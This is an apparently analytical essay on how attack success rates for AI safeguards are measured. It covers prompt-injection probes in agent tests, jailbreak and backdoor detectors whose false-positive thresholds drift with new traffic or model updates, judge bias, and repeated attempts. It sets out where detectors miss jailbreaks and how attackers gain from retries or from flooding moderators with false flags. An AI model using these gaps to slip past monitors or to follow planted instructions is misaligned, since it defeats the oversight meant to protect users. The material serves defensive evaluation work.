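Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 report on the company's tests of the model, gives attack success rates with and without safeguards for coding, computer-use and browser agents. In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards are probes that check tool outputs for planted instructions. In the browser test, "auto mode" combines those probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

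The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded without and then with the safeguards. All three models used extended reasoning.

| Agent | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56/0.18 | 7.03/2.09 | 0.45/0.41 |
| Computer use | 0.54/0.25 | 7.14/5.11 | 0.82/0.46 |
| Browser | 3.70/0 | 31.5/0.08 | 29.7/0 |

These rates are per attempt. When attackers could try each coding scenario 200 times, they broke 13 of 40 scenarios on Opus 5 without the probes and 4 with them.

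In coding, changing the model reduced attack success more than adding the probes did. Attack success without safeguards fell by a factor of about 12 from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, while the probes reduced it by a factor of three on either model. In browser use, auto mode made the larger difference and nearly closed the gap between a model on which attacks succeeded 30% of the time and one on which they succeeded 4% of the time.

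The probes had almost no measurable effect on Mythos 5 in coding. Attackers broke 11 scenarios with the probes on and 8 with them off. A detector can't make an attack succeed, so this difference must be due to chance, and small differences in the table mean little.

Anthropic describes the two layers of auto mode as failing independently, but it reports only their combined result. Readers therefore can't compare the joint failure rate with the product of the two layers' separate failure rates.

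The card's section on prompt injection gives no false positive rate for the probes or auto mode, and no count of the ordinary tasks they interrupt. The omission matters to customers because Anthropic runs the probes in every session of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, whether or not the user turns on auto mode.

The same gap makes it hard to interpret improvements in the safeguards. In a post on browser agents, Anthropic reported that attacks on the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with new ones. That drop could come from a better detector or from a lower threshold that flags more content, both malicious and harmless.

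## Jailbreak detectors whose thresholds were set on clean prompts and then used elsewhere

A detector's published false-positive rate (FPR) holds only for the conditions of the original test. Designers often set the threshold on a few hundred or a few thousand clean prompts. Others then run the detector on different prompts, or keep using it after the guarded model is updated. The FPR can then rise to several times its target, and lowering it again can let many more attacks through. Most of the evidence here concerns jailbreak detectors, which look for prompts written to make a language model answer a request it should refuse.

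### The threshold as a quantile

The designer picks a target FPR, a, and puts the threshold at the (1 − a) quantile of the clean scores, the value that only a share a of them exceed. For a calibration set C and a detector that gives input x the score s(x),

threshold = (1 − a) quantile of {s(x) : x in C}.

For a target false positive rate a, the threshold is the k-th highest of n clean scores, where k is about a × n. With 1,000 clean prompts and a 1% target, it is the tenth highest score. Qin and colleagues used this rule with a = 5%, the 95th percentile, for their image detector.

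The FPR in use can differ from a for three reasons:

- Sampling error: another random set of clean prompts from the same source would have given a different threshold.
- Different inputs: the clean prompts in use come from a different source than the calibration set.
- A changed model: many detectors read the guarded model's internal activity, so an update to that model changes the scores of prompts that are themselves unchanged.

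A larger calibration set reduces only the sampling error.

### How much depends on the draw

Sampling error has an exact distribution. Suppose the calibration prompts and the new prompts are independent draws from one source, and no two scores tie. Pick a clean prompt at random and ask what share of all clean prompts would score higher. That share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, whatever the detector's scores look like. The share above the k-th highest calibration score is therefore the k-th smallest of n such random numbers, which follows a beta distribution:

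FPR ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the equivalent result for conformal prediction, which uses the same kind of threshold to put error guarantees on a model's predictions. Marques (2023) stresses in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* that the distribution does not depend on the model. A good detector and a bad one with the same target FPR and number of calibration prompts therefore have the same sampling error in their FPR.

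The average FPR is k/(n + 1). When that equals the target a, the variance is a(1 − a)/(n + 2), which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also gives. The table applies this to a 1% target.

| Clean prompts | Rank of the threshold score | Standard deviation of the FPR | Range for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2nd highest | 0.70 points | 0.12% to 2.75% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 0.31 points | 0.48% to 1.70% |
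| 10,000 | 100th highest | 0.10 points | 0.81% to 1.20% |

With 200 clean prompts each, two designers could correctly follow the same procedure on the same detector and get FPRs that differ by a factor of ten. With fewer than 99 prompts, even setting the threshold at the highest clean score gives an average FPR above 1%.

The standard deviation of the false positive rate (FPR), as a fraction of its target, is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of calibration prompts above the threshold. A lower target therefore needs more prompts for the same relative precision. *A Gentle Introduction* recommends about 1,000 calibration inputs for most purposes, but its example uses a 10% error rate, which makes k 100. At an FPR of 1%, the same relative precision requires about 10,000 inputs.

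For a target FPR of 5%, the formula predicts that one calibration set in twenty will give an FPR above 5.7% if the set has 2,500 inputs, and above 8.9% if it has 100. Yun and colleagues measured values close to both figures for their image detector.

A quantile threshold "guarantees" an FPR of 1% only on average over calibration sets. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the tail of the beta distribution shows how often a calibration set gives an FPR well above the target. Testing adds error because researchers estimate the FPR from a limited number of new inputs. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the resulting distribution, the beta-binomial. With 200 calibration prompts, 500 test prompts and a 5% target, the standard deviation is 1.5 points from calibration alone and 1.8 points with testing included.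 A measured FPR of 7% would then be unremarkable, but 20% would need another explanation.

### From curated instructions to real users

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set detector thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions for an assistant. To test the thresholds on prompts from a different source, they then ran the detectors on 500 clean prompts that real users wrote, taken from ToxicChat.

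Four of the five detectors use the guarded model's internal activity. The fifth, windowed perplexity, measures only how improbable the text is. MTK, one of the four, compares the model's response to a prompt at each layer with its responses to 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. The guarded models were four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. The table gives the realised FPR on ToxicChat.

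| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's false positive rate was 2.3 to 5.4 times its target. But on Llama-2, the rate stayed close to 5% for Dolly prompts outside the calibration set, so the threshold worked on the kind of prompt used to set it.

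Sampling error can't account for most of these rates. The researchers calculate that a sample of 200 prompts would push the measured rate above about 9% by chance only one time in twenty, and 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher than that. They also set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples of the same size, and its FPR stayed lower than with the Dolly threshold.

The most likely cause is that these detectors rate Dolly prompts as unusually harmless. Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, which put the threshold too low. For MTK and the linear probe, part of the reason is that Dolly also supplied some of their benign reference prompts. The researchers removed exact duplicates from the calibration set, but the remaining Dolly prompts still resemble those reference prompts.

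On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model again had false positive rates above 5%. Some WildChat prompts may be attacks that the automatic labels missed, but removing those with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed the rates little. Thresholds set on one dataset of real user prompts worked better on the other than thresholds set on Dolly did, though not perfectly. Moving to new traffic does not always raise the rate. With a threshold set on WildChat, Anthropic refused a smaller share of production traffic than it had targeted.

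### What the lower false-positive rate cost

Tehabsim and colleagues then set new thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. This brought MTK's FPR on other ToxicChat prompts back down to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but also lowered its detection rate. The next table gives the average detection rate across twelve jailbreak families for some of the combinations.

| Detector and guarded model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
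|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama-2 | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 11.6% | 93.3% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe, Mistral | 30.4% | 75.4% | 35.0% |
| Linear probe, Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |
| HiddenDetect, Mistral | 2.6% | 3.7% | 9.4% |

MTK caught 96.5% of jailbreaks at a nominal FPR of 5%, but it couldn't achieve both rates at once on real users' prompts. HiddenDetect on Mistral had the opposite problem, because its threshold, set on Dolly, was too high for ToxicChat. The table isn't a ranking of detectors, as the researchers had to adapt some of them to models their designers hadn't used.

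Averages over twelve families hide much larger differences. These are MTK's detection rates for six of the families at the ToxicChat threshold:

| Jailbreak family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| nanoGCG | 42.9% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| DrAttack | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
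| Jailbreaks found in the wild | 96.3% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 72.5% |

The paper gives MTK's detection rate with the Dolly threshold for only one family of prompts. On Llama-2, MTK caught 39 of 42 nanoGCG prompts with that threshold and 18 of 42 with the ToxicChat threshold. If the twelve families' rates with the Dolly threshold average 96.5%, their miss rates add up to about 42 percentage points. The nanoGCG prompts account for 7 of those, which leaves 35, so MTK must have caught at least about 65% of every other family. With the ToxicChat threshold, it caught 3.4% of the prompts in Zulu.

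A small change in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate, as the SAA result on Llama-2 shows. MTK flagged 27 of the 500 clean test prompts and caught 57 of the 500 SAA prompts. At a threshold low enough to flag 38 clean prompts, it would have caught all 500 SAA prompts, because nearly all of their scores sit in a narrow band just below the threshold that was used. The AUROC for this family, 0.942, does not show this sensitivity to the threshold.

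With 1,000 calibration prompts and a 5% target, sampling error gives the FPR a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so a different draw of prompts could change the detection rate for SAA on Llama-2 considerably. Tehabsim and colleagues describe the failure to detect SAA on Llama-3 as stable. All 500 SAA prompts contain the same underlying request, but MTK did no better in a test with 850 different requests, catching 11.2% on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3.

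The 100% on Mistral overstates how well MTK typically detects SAA. MTK's designers fixed a random seed that determines, among other things, which reference prompts the detector uses. Over 50 seeds, the median detection rate for SAA on Mistral was 30.3%. When the researchers redrew only the reference prompts and held everything else fixed, the rate still ranged from 0% to 100%. A published detection rate therefore applies only if the reference prompts also stay the same.

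At a 1% false-positive target, no detector that used the guarded model's activity had an average detection rate above 41.6% across the twelve attack families, although average AUROC was as high as 0.962. The attacks were all published prompts whose writers weren't trying to avoid the detector. The detection rates also include attacks that might not have worked on the guarded model.

### One threshold, several kinds of clean text

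Detectors that read only the text have the same difficulty. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, took three of the prompt-injection detectors common in tests of software agents and set each threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 clean prompts. The thresholds then stayed fixed. These are the FPRs on three other collections of clean text:

| Detector | Emails and tables | Ordinary chat prompts | Harmless prompts with suspicious words |
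|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 39.7% | 1.3% | 46.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 14.5% | 16.6% | 19.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (smaller version) | 2.7% | 19.6% | 13.0% |

Seven of the nine rates are at least 13 times the target, far more than sampling error could explain with a sample of 399. No single correction would fix them all, because ProtectAI v2 stays near its target on chat prompts but fails on emails, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 does the reverse.

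At its default threshold, the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 0.6% of the clean AgentDojo outputs in Liu's replay. In Biswas's test, the 1% target put the threshold at an estimated attack probability of only 0.4%, so the detector flagged text that it scored as almost certainly harmless. It still missed 53% of the attacks in the collection that supplied the calibration prompts.

A fixed threshold can also be too strict. Biswas used a general-purpose language model as a fourth detector, asking it whether each text contained an injection. On emails and tables, its FPR was 0.1% instead of 1%, and it missed 80.5% of one type of planted instruction despite an AUROC of 0.909 on that type. Biswas attributes the misses entirely to the threshold, but the detector itself is probably responsible for some of them. A lower threshold would catch more, but the AUROC doesn't show how many it would catch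 at an FPR of 1%.

The cause of the shift is easy to see with some detectors. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. It uses a technique that many companies already run to save time, in which a small model drafts the next few words and the large model accepts or rejects them. The large model usually rejects many more of the drafted words when a backdoor is active, so the detector flags answers where the large model accepts unusually few drafted words.

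The normal acceptance rate depends on the task. On clean inputs it averaged about 83% for maths problems and 68% for summaries, because a summary can continue in more ways than a calculation. A threshold that suits maths problems would therefore flag many ordinary summaries. The score still separated clean from triggered answers, with an AUROC of 0.874 for summaries and at least 0.965 for chat, maths and code. Wen and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on the service's own recent traffic and resetting it as the traffic changes, which would keep a single detector usable for all of these tasks.

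### Updating the model behind the detector

Even if the prompts never change, an update to the guarded model can change the FPR. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on one version of a model to recognise harmful prompts and set the threshold for a 1% FPR. They then replaced the model with its successor, leaving the probe and threshold unchanged. The study covers 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters. Two of the updates were tested with two sets of prompts, making 18 cases in total.

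Shire and Kim counted a case as damaged if the FPR at least doubled or fell to half or less.

| Updates | FPR at least doubled | In between | FPR halved or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, mostly from a base model to its chat version | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Second phase, mostly from one chat model to another | 2 | 6 | 1 |

A base model has only learned to continue text, and its chat version has had further training to follow instructions. The first phase looks far worse, but the phases also differed in how the probe read the prompts and how the researchers chose the updates, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference to the kind of update.

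These counts are somewhat uncertain. To average out sampling error, Shire and Kim randomly split the clean prompts into calibration and test sets 1,000 times. In four of the ten cases where the FPR doubled on average, the range across the splits included increases smaller than a doubling. When the second-phase probe used only the last position of the prompt, instead of averaging over the user's message, the FPR doubled in none of the nine cases and fell by half or more in three.

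These are five of the updates:

| Update | Change in FPR | TPR before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | × 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | × 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | × 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
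| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the worst case, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio of those averages is 15, while 17.4 is the average of the ratios over the 1,000 splits. The AUROC fell by 0.0058, and none of the other 17 cases had a larger AUROC change in either direction.

A detector's error rates at a fixed threshold can change even if its AUROC doesn't. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the prompts keep their order and the AUROC stays the same, but some prompts cross the threshold. This is roughly what happened in the first row, where the detector flagged more harmful prompts and more clean ones. The TPR rose in all ten cases in which the FPR at least doubled, so an operator would notice complaints from users rather than missed attacks.

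The case in the last row is more dangerous. The FPR fell to about a twentieth of its old value and the TPR halved, so the detector missed more attacks while raising fewer of the false alarms that might have led someone to check it. There was only one such case, which is too few to tell how common they are.

The relative changes were smaller with a looser target. At 5%, the FPR at least doubled in 5 of the 18 cases and halved in one. A 5% target still isn't a safe choice, because doubling a 5% FPR is more likely to make the detector unusable than doubling a 1% FPR. Small calibration sets can also hide real damage at 1%. For seven updates in the first phase, Shire and Kim compared each threshold's error after the update with the sampling error it had before. The error clearly increased in two of the seven updates at a 1% target and in six at 5%.

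### Checking and resetting the threshold

An operator can check whether the FPR has moved by running the stored calibration prompts through the updated model and counting how many the detector flags. This requires no new labels or example attacks. Shire and Kim tested this check on 156 cases across many layers of the models in the first phase. It identified 93.6% of the damaged cases and correctly cleared 88.6% of the others. A rule based on a large drop in AUROC, or a low AUROC after the update, identified 1.9% of the damaged cases.

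They also tested a check that uses only the average μ and standard deviation σ of the clean scores, before (0) and after (1) the update. It treats the scores as normally distributed and estimates

FPR after / FPR before ≈ P(Z > (T − μ₁)/σ₁) / P(Z > (T − μ₀)/σ₀),

where T is the threshold and Z a standard normal variable. This identified 91.8% of the damaged cases and cleared 89.8% of the others, about as well as counting. The close agreement suggests that updates mostly shift and stretch the clean scores without rearranging them much.

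The operator can then reset the threshold by recomputing the 99th percentile from the stored prompts' new scores, without changing the probe. In the nine first-phase cases, doing this with 1,000 prompts brought the average FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts must still resemble the traffic, because a reset corrects for the changed model but not for different users.

A reset doesn't always restore the original detection rate. In one case, the update raised the TPR from 39.6% to 79.1%, and the reset lowered it to 35.1%. With another set of prompts, the same update raised the TPR from 71.3% to 89.4%, and the reset lowered it to 62.6%. In the other seven cases, the TPR after the reset was close to the original rate or above it.

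### The same reset can cost nothing or a great deal

Suppose clean inputs have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attacked inputs have the same spread around a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false positive rate. The detector then catches 75% of attacks and misses 25%. If 80% of attacks fool the guarded model, independently of whether the detector flags them, the overall attack success rate is 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%.

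If every clean score rises by 1 and the attack scores stay the same, the FPR at the old threshold becomes the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.33 − 1 = 1.33, or about 9%. The overall attack success rate is still 20%, because the attack scores haven't changed. Clean scores could shift like this after a model update, or because the clean prompts now come from different people, as in the move from Dolly to ToxicChat.

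To get the FPR back to 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold by 1, to 3.33. The detector then misses 63% of attacks, and the overall attack success rate is 0.8 × 0.63, or about 50%. The table also includes two other shifts.

| What changed | Threshold | FPR | TPR | Overall attack success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 20% | 0.983 |
| Clean scores up by 1 | Old, 2.33 | 9% | 75% | 20% | 0.921 |
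| Clean scores up by 1 | Reset, 3.33 | 1% | 37% | 50% | 0.921 |
| All scores up by 1 | Old, 2.33 | 9% | 95% | 4% | 0.983 |
| All scores up by 1 | Reset, 3.33 | 1% | 75% | 20% | 0.983 |
| All scores down by 1 | Old, 2.33 | 0.04% | 37% | 50% | 0.983 |
| All scores down by 1 | Reset, 1.33 | 1% | 75% | 20% | 0.983 |

If all the scores shift together, resetting the threshold fully restores the original performance. If only the clean scores rise, the two groups overlap more than before, and no threshold can recover the original pair of 1% and 20%. The operator then has to choose a compromise, such as an FPR of 5% with an overall attack success rate of about 29%.

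An operator who reruns stored clean prompts sees the false positive rate rise from 1% to 9% whether or not attack scores have risen too. Resetting the threshold leaves overall attack success at 20% if attack scores have also risen, but raises it to 50% if they haven't. The operator needs to score attacked inputs to find out which has happened.

The example's assumption of independence is sometimes roughly correct. Biswas ran 210 planted instructions against a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 41% of them worked. ProtectAI v2 missed 68% of the 210. Multiplying the two rates gives 28%, close to the 26% that both worked and went unflagged. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, the product was 23% and the measured share was 25%. However, 210 attacks are too few to rule out a moderate dependence, and for other detectors the product has been wrong by a factor of seven.

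## How the definitions differ, and what a full report would contain

Researchers define attack success rate in different ways, so two systems with a rate of 16% can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. The table compares nine evaluations published between 2017 and 2026. In the last column, "classifier" means the classifier attack success rate and "overall" means the overall attack success rate.

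| Study | What counts as fooled | Denominator | Threshold | Attacker knew of the detector | Rates reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Attacker's chosen label | All attacked images | Varied with the detector | Tested both ways | TPR, FPR, overall |
| Malinin and Gales | Whatever label the attacker wanted | All attempts | Where the overall rate equals the FPR | Mostly no | Overall, AUROC |
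| Qin and colleagues | Chosen label, or any wrong one | All attacked images | 95th percentile of clean scores | Tested both ways | Classifier, overall |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Wrong label | All attacked images, but unclear for the miss rate | No fixed FPR | No | Classifier, miss rate, overall, F1 |
| Bryniarski and colleagues | Attacker's chosen label | All attacked images | FPR of 5% and 50% | Yes | Overall, ROC curve |
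| Yun and colleagues | Wrong label | Mostly images labelled correctly before the attack | Quantile of clean scores, usually for a 5% FPR | Tested both ways | Mostly robust accuracy |
| Sharma and colleagues | Answer with half the detail of an unrestricted model's | Sampled bounty prompts, or prompts that work on an unrestricted model | Most attacks caught within limits on refusals | Yes, in the bounty programme | Success with and without detectors, refusals |
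| Liu | Not measured | All tool outputs containing planted text | Default, or 1% FPR on the test's own clean outputs | No | TPR, FPR, AUROC, blocked tasks |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | Not measured | All attack prompts in a family | Quantile of clean prompts, for a 1% or 5% FPR | No | TPR by family, realised FPR, AUROC |

No two rows agree in every column. The image studies have a clear test of success, which is whether the label is wrong. The language model studies don't, and the last two don't measure success at all. Liu replayed tool calls, so there was no agent for an attack to fool. Tehabsim and colleagues tried two common methods of labelling harmful answers, but checked the labels by hand and found that they didn't reliably identify answers someone could act on. They therefore interpret their TPR as the share of attack prompts detected, which may differ from the share of harmful answers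 prevented.

### One set of counts, five rates

In the worked example, 160 of 1,000 attacked images fooled the classifier and went unflagged. Suppose the classifier had already mislabelled 50 of those 160 before the attack, and had labelled the other 950 images correctly. The table gives each rate with and without those 50 images.

| Rate | All 1,000 images | Without the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier attack success | 800/1,000 = 80% | 750/950 = 78.9% |
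| TPR over all attacks | 700/1,000 = 70% | 700/950 = 73.7% |
| TPR over attacks that fooled the classifier | 640/800 = 80% | 640/750 = 85.3% |
| Conditional evasion | 160/800 = 20% | 110/750 = 14.7% |
| Overall attack success | 160/1,000 = 16% | 110/950 = 11.6% |

The first column contains 80% twice, once as the attacker's success against the classifier and once as the detector's success against those same attacks.

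Leaving out the 50 images lowers the overall rate from 16% to 11.6% without any change to the system or the attack. Yun and colleagues exclude such images from their main definition, whereas Qin and colleagues' untargeted rate includes them. The 11.6% rate better measures what the attack achieved. But 16% is the relevant rate for an attacker who only wants the system to accept a wrong label, even if the classifier would have made the mistake anyway.

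The correction also depends on what the detector does with images that the classifier already got wrong. If the flagged images included 30 more of these, the rate would be 110 out of 920, or 12.0%. The classifier's clean accuracy alone isn't enough to work out how many of them were flagged.

### When two rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when a difference in attack success rates is good evidence that one system is safer, or one attack stronger, than another. They treat each measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attackers make, and what the attackers know and can do.

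They consider a comparison meaningful if the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each test measures its probability accurately (measurement validity).

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on the language model Llama 2. One attack had a success rate of 89%, based on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the other had a success rate of 31%, based on a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent responses succeeds 98% of the time. They liken the published comparison to judging a new treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

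Attack success rates can be misleading if the test prompts are harmless or if models answer them without an attack. In a study that used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, between 31% and 52% worked on the models without any attack. Some were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and judged that answering would clearly violate it for one prompt, be borderline for seven, and be clearly allowed for two.

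The judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, can also bias the result. If a judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes, then for a true success rate α,

measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α), on average.

In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that t is 76% and f is 16% for the first system, and t is 90% and f is 30% for the second. Using the same judge for both systems therefore doesn't make the comparison fair.

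With a good detector, f matters most, because nearly all attacks fail. If the true overall rate α is 0.5%, and the judge recognises 90% of successes (t) and counts 1% of failures as successes (f), the measured rate would be about 1.4%, nearly three times the true one. A researcher who has measured t and f on hand-labelled answers can solve the formula for α.

Two judges can give very different success rates for the same attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and sent them to three open models. The attack's success rate was 96.0% under a keyword check, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% under a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The attack ranked first of eight under the keyword check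 and last under the language model. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to show how accurate the language model was, but the keyword check was clearly wrong in many cases. For one of the three open models, 31 of the 50 answers they read only translated the request back into English.

None of these examples includes a detector. With a detector, the FPR has to match too.

These conditions apply to comparisons of rates. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming can also be valuable without measuring anything, since a single successful attack is enough to reveal a weakness.

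### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. With a 16% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.16)^10 ≈ 83%.

The formula assumes that every target is equally vulnerable. If attacks always succeeded on 16% of targets and never on the rest, the rate would still be 16% after ten attempts. If each attempt had a 32% chance of succeeding on half the targets and no chance on the rest, the rate after ten attempts would be about 49%. Whenever targets differ in vulnerability, applying the formula to their average success rate overestimates the result, even if the attempts on each target are independent.

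In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 as a coding agent, the attack success rate was 0.56% per attempt. At that rate, 200 independent attempts per scenario would break about 67% of scenarios, but the attackers broke 13 of 40, or about a third.

Attempts on one target may also depend on each other. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an automated attacker got several turns at each of 100 queries, and learned after each turn whether it had evaded the detector and fooled the model. Despite this feedback, it succeeded less often than the formula predicts for the same number of fresh starts, whatever the number of turns. The calculation used a separate success rate for each query, so differences in difficulty between queries don't explain the result. Perhaps an attacker that builds on a failed attempt tends to repeat its mistakes.

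A forecast for many attempts also depends heavily on the detector's TPR. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated attacks on a software agent with a detector and a method of marking text from outside sources. When they assumed that the agent's defences weaken with every attempt, attacks succeeded within ten attempts 99.8% of the time. The success rate fell to 86.5% when they replaced part of the simulation with measurements of how often a small open model obeyed planted instructions, and assumed a fixed TPR of 60%.

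Nobody had measured the 60% true positive rate (TPR). In the simulation, attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time per attempt without the detector. If the detector independently misses 40% of those successful attacks, the formula gives an 87% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, close to the simulated figure. That chance would be about 37% with a TPR of 90%, and about 98% with a TPR of 30%. The simulation therefore can't show whether the detector would stop a persistent attacker.

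Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the same defences on two real models. On the smaller one, the most successful type of attack worked 21% of the time. They applied the formula to each of the 13 tasks separately and averaged the results, which gave 38% over ten attempts. Applying it to the 21% average would have given about 91%. The lower figure would fit attacks that sometimes work on about five of the tasks and never on the others.

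On the larger model, none of the 156 attacks succeeded, so the calculation gives a 0% success rate for any number of attempts. But the 95% interval for a single attempt extends to about 2%, which could mean roughly 20% over ten attempts. The attacks were fixed in advance, so neither result covers an attacker who adapts to the detector.

Testing each request only once can also make a system look safer than it is. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, and with one response each, none succeeded under any of their three judges. With 100 responses each, half succeeded under the language-model judge and all succeeded under the keyword check. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic, so part of the increase may be judging error. If a judge mistook 1% of failures for successes and its errors were independent, it would find at least one false success in 100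 failed responses 63% of the time.

What the operator does after a flag can matter more than the number of attempts. In the worked example, 70% of attempts are flagged, 16% succeed unflagged and 14% fail unflagged. Suppose the operator closes an account after its first flag. The attacker can then try again only after an unflagged failure, so the chance of ever succeeding is

0.16 / (1 − 0.14) ≈ 19%

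if attempts are independent, compared with 83% over ten attempts when flags have no lasting consequences. An attacker with ten accounts would be back to about 87%.

Researchers also differ on how to combine several attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) aims to measure how reliable an attack is, so it counts an attack on a request as successful only if every attempt succeeds, which is stricter than the usual rule. If each of ten independent attempts has a 90% chance of success, at least one succeeds almost every time, but all ten succeed only 35% of the time.

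### Correctly classified but flagged

The overall attack success rate does not count inputs that the classifier labels correctly and the detector flags. In the worked example, this happened to 60 attacked images. Someone may have to deal with these flags even though the attacks failed.

*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) tested attacks that alter a text so that the detector flags it but the classifier still labels it correctly. In the paper's scenario, a website uses a classifier to sort posts and a detector to look for tampering, and a human moderator reviews the flagged posts. A moderator who keeps seeing flags on correctly labeled posts may stop trusting the detector, and the company may eventually remove it.

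One test used AG News, a collection of news texts in four categories. The detector, FGWS, replaces rare words with common synonyms and flags a text if the classifier's confidence drops by more than a set amount. It flagged 685 of 1,000 altered texts, and the classifier had labelled 673 of those correctly. The published accuracies supply the remaining counts:

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
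| Classifier wrong | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Classifier right | 673 | 303 | 976 |
| Total | 685 | 315 | 1,000 |

Before the attack, the detector flagged about 181 of the original texts and the classifier mislabelled 58.

By the usual measures, the attack failed. The classifier made fewer mistakes than before, and the overall attack success rate was 1.2%. An attacker had altered every text, so the detector's 685 flags count as true positives, giving a TPR of 68.5%. Rusert counts the same flags as false positives, because the texts kept their meaning and the classifier handled them well. The share of texts flagged rose from 18.1% to 68.5%, so the moderator has nearly four times as many to review. (Rusert's table of false-positive rates gives 50.4% for this test, which is the increase in percentage points.)

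Rusert also showed three people 40 texts of each kind, along with the classifier's label and the detector's verdict, and asked whether an attacker had modified the text. Their majority answer matched the detector's verdict on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts from an ordinary attack and 41% of texts from the new attack. People evidently disagree with many of these flags. We can still only guess whether moderators would come to distrust the detector over weeks of work, as Axelsson could only guess about intrusion alarms.

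A simple remedy is to ignore a flag when the classifier's confidence is above about 90%. On AG News, this raised the share of the new attack's texts that FGWS left unflagged from 34.9% to 82.6%, averaged over three classifiers. But it also lowered detection of an ordinary attack from 96.8% to 88.9%. Every text in that comparison had fooled the classifier, so the share of successful attacks that went undetected more than tripled, from 3.2% to 11.1%.

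### What to report

A full report on a system with a detector would include:

- What counts as fooled, who or what judges it, and how often the judge is wrong. The translated requests that Nguyen and colleagues tested had a success rate of 96.0% or 2.7%, depending on the judge.
- The number of attacked inputs in each of the four cells: fooled or not, and flagged or not. For Rassul and Rashid's agent detector, multiplying the separate rates would have overstated attack success sevenfold.
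- The same four counts for clean inputs. Qin and colleagues' published rates don't show how many correctly read damaged digits their detector flagged.
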